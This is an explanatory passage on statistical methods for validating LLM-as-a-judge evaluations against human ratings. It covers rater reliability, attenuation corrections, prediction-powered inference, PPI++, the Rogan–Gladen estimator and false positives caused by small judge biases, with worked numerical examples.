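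Averaging over experts makes the ratings more reliable, as averaging over runs does for a judge. An ICC of 0.20 to 0.26 for one expert rises to about 0.69 to 0.76 for the average of nine, the typical number for a session. For softening sustain talk, the ICC of the nine-expert average is only about 0.22. The study therefore treats the panel's average as a professional comparison rather than an error-free standard.

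Random errors in the human scores lower a judge's correlation with them, even if the judge is perfect. The classic formula is

```
observed correlation = true correlation × √(judge reliability × human reliability)
```

Suppose a judge's long-run scores correlate at 0.90 with the average of an unlimited number of experts. If the judge's reliability is 0.90 and the human scores' is 0.60, the observed correlation will be about 0.66. Researchers can rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation, but this only works if the human errors are random. If all the experts favour long essays, their scores will be reliable and the formula will not correct the bias.

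The formula also helps to tell whether a low correlation comes from a poor judge or from unreliable human scores. Tiwari's nine annotators agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs and a reliability of 0.996 for their average score. Correcting for human error would leave the judges' correlations at 0.28 and 0.34, so random human error does not explain why they are low. This correction is impossible for the Portuguese essays in Sunkavalli's audit because the markers' reliability is unknown.

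### The human ceiling

Researchers often compare a judge with a "human ceiling", which is how well people agree with one another. The name is misleading, because a judge can exceed this ceiling without being better than people. If a single expert's reliability is 0.23, two experts' scores will correlate at about 0.23. A perfect judge's scores would correlate with one expert's at √0.23, or about 0.48, because only the expert's scores contain error. A judge that reached 0.35 would exceed the ceiling and still be far from perfect.

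Comparing a judge with a consensus also gives the judge an advantage, since a consensus contains less error than one person's ratings. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77. Alpha between GPT-4o and the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, but it was 0.76 when the researchers treated GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the clinicians. The second comparison is fairer, and it suggests that GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

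This is one of the better results for an LLM judge, and the four models were very consistent, with alphas of 0.92 to 0.98 over five runs. But the models missed between 16 and 24 of the 106 ratings that the clinicians' consensus put in the most harmful category. In a safety test, a missed danger usually matters more than a false alarm, but a single overall coefficient counts both the same. Some of the misses may be debatable, because the clinicians' most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

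### Texts with several defensible scores

More raters will not remove every disagreement. Half the readers of an experimental story might give it a 4 because the plot is hard to follow, while the other half give it an 8 because the confusion suits the theme. The average is 6, which no reader gave. Measured against that average, a judge that returned a 6 would look perfect, and one that returned an 8 would look two points wrong despite agreeing with half the readers.

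*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studies items that have more than one correct rating. It finds that the choice of judge can depend on how researchers ask for ratings, combine them and measure agreement. Common methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

One remedy is to ask readers to mark every score they consider defensible, and to count the judge as wrong only when its score falls outside that set. Another is to compare the spread of the judge's scores with the spread of the readers' scores. Either way, researchers should keep the individual ratings, because an average of 6 could come from readers who disagreed or from readers who all gave the story a 6.

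### Correcting an average with human scores

A modest number of human scores can also correct a judge's average score. The main method is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes this as accepting that judges are biased and correcting for the bias statistically.

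Suppose a judge scores 1,000 stories, and people also score 100 of them, chosen at random. On the 900 stories without human scores, the judge's average is 6.4. On the other 100, the judge's average is 6.5 and the people's is 5.7. The judge is therefore about 0.8 points too generous, and

```
corrected average = judge's average − (judge's average error on the human-scored texts)
                  = 6.4 − 0.8
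                  = 5.6
```

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance for correct-or-incorrect verdicts. The same reasoning works for scores. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1.8 and its errors have one of 1.2, then

```
standard error = √(1.8² / 900 + 1.2² / 100) = 0.13
```

The corrected 95% interval is 5.6 ± 0.26. The judge's scores alone would give 6.4 ± 0.12, which is narrower but centred on the wrong value. The 100 human scores alone, with a standard deviation of 1.8, would give 5.7 ± 0.35.

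A refinement called PPI++ starts from the average human score and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's two averages. The fraction depends on how well the judge predicts the human scores. For a useless judge it is close to zero, so the result is nearly the human average. Here the fraction is about 0.70, which gives 5.7 + 0.70 × (6.4 − 6.5), or 5.63.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human scores the combined data are worth:

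```
effective human scores = human-scored texts / (1 − r² × (1 − human-scored texts / all texts))
```

Here *r* is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores. In this example it is 0.78, so the 100 human scores are as informative as about 220 would be without the judge. Having the judge score more stories would help only a little, because even an unlimited number would not raise that figure above about 253.

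Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using in this way if *r*² is at least 0.4, and not if it is below 0.2. For Tiwari's two judges, *r*² was 0.08 and 0.12. With the better judge, 100 human scores out of 1,000 would be only as useful as about 112 without it.

### False positives from a judge that agrees with people

The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. Suppose two writing tools produce equally good essays, but one adds headings, and the judge scores every essay exactly as people do except that it adds 0.3 points for headings. With 200 essays from each tool and a standard deviation of 1.5, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.995 with people's. Yet an ordinary *t*-test on the judge's scores will find a "significant" difference between the tools about half the time, and about 98% of the time with 800 essays from each.

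Arawjo's simulations show the same pattern. With scores on a continuous scale, the false-positive rate rose as the judge's scores correlated more strongly with people's. On rating scales, the rate was highest when coefficients such as the ICC were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect" agreement. This is likely because high agreement means little random error, so the test can detect even a small bias. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the false-positive rate, but the rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

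Arawjo therefore advises against ever running a test on raw judge scores alone, and provides corrected versions of nine common tests, including the paired *t*-test, the Wilcoxon test and Friedman's test. In the simulations, the corrected tests' false-positive rates stayed close to 5%. The advice applies to claims about quality as people see it. The earlier tests on runs and judges don't need correction because they are about the judge's own scores.

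### What the correction assumes

The people must score a random sample of the same texts. If they scored only the stories on which the judge's runs disagree, and the judge were 1.5 points too generous on those, the corrected average would be 4.9 instead of 5.6. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human scores for each condition in a comparison, and the same texts in every condition if the test is paired. Nobody should use the human-scored texts to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then make fewer errors on them than on the rest.

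The correction also treats the human scores as the truth. Random human errors only widen the interval, but if all the raters are half a point too lenient, the corrected average will be half a point too high. The correction works only for averages, because subtracting a constant from an individual student's score doesn't remove the errors specific to that score.

Another method needs a different assumption. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

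```
true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and passes 60% of texts, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the true pass rate is 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. The human-scored texts can have a different pass rate from the new ones, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same for both. Prediction-powered inference would be biased if the pass rates differed. But when the human-scored texts are a random sample, Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples.

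When the denominator, known as Youden's J, is small, a small change in the judge's pass rate greatly changes the estimate. For the judge that passed 94 of 100 stories, J is 0.96 + 0.20 − 1, or about 0.16. If that judge passed 90% of a new batch instead of 94%, the estimated true pass rate would fall from 90% to 64%. The specificity of 20% also comes from only ten stories, so the estimate would be nearly useless.

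Even with a good judge, the method may not be worth using. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the corrected estimate can be more precise than one based on the same number of human verdicts alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

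It is tempting to measure the error rates once and reuse them for every system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. Two judges marked answers to multiple-choice questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the answer key gave the true accuracy. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge:

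| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Applying the same pair of error rates to both Qwen's and Gemma's answers made an already wrong estimate much worse, because Youden's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size, and its interval narrowly missed the true value.

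Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero, as it did here, is a strong warning against using the same error rates for both systems. Sharing them can still mislead when the interval includes zero. On the mathematics questions, the interval included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction produced a "significant" difference of 8.9 points.
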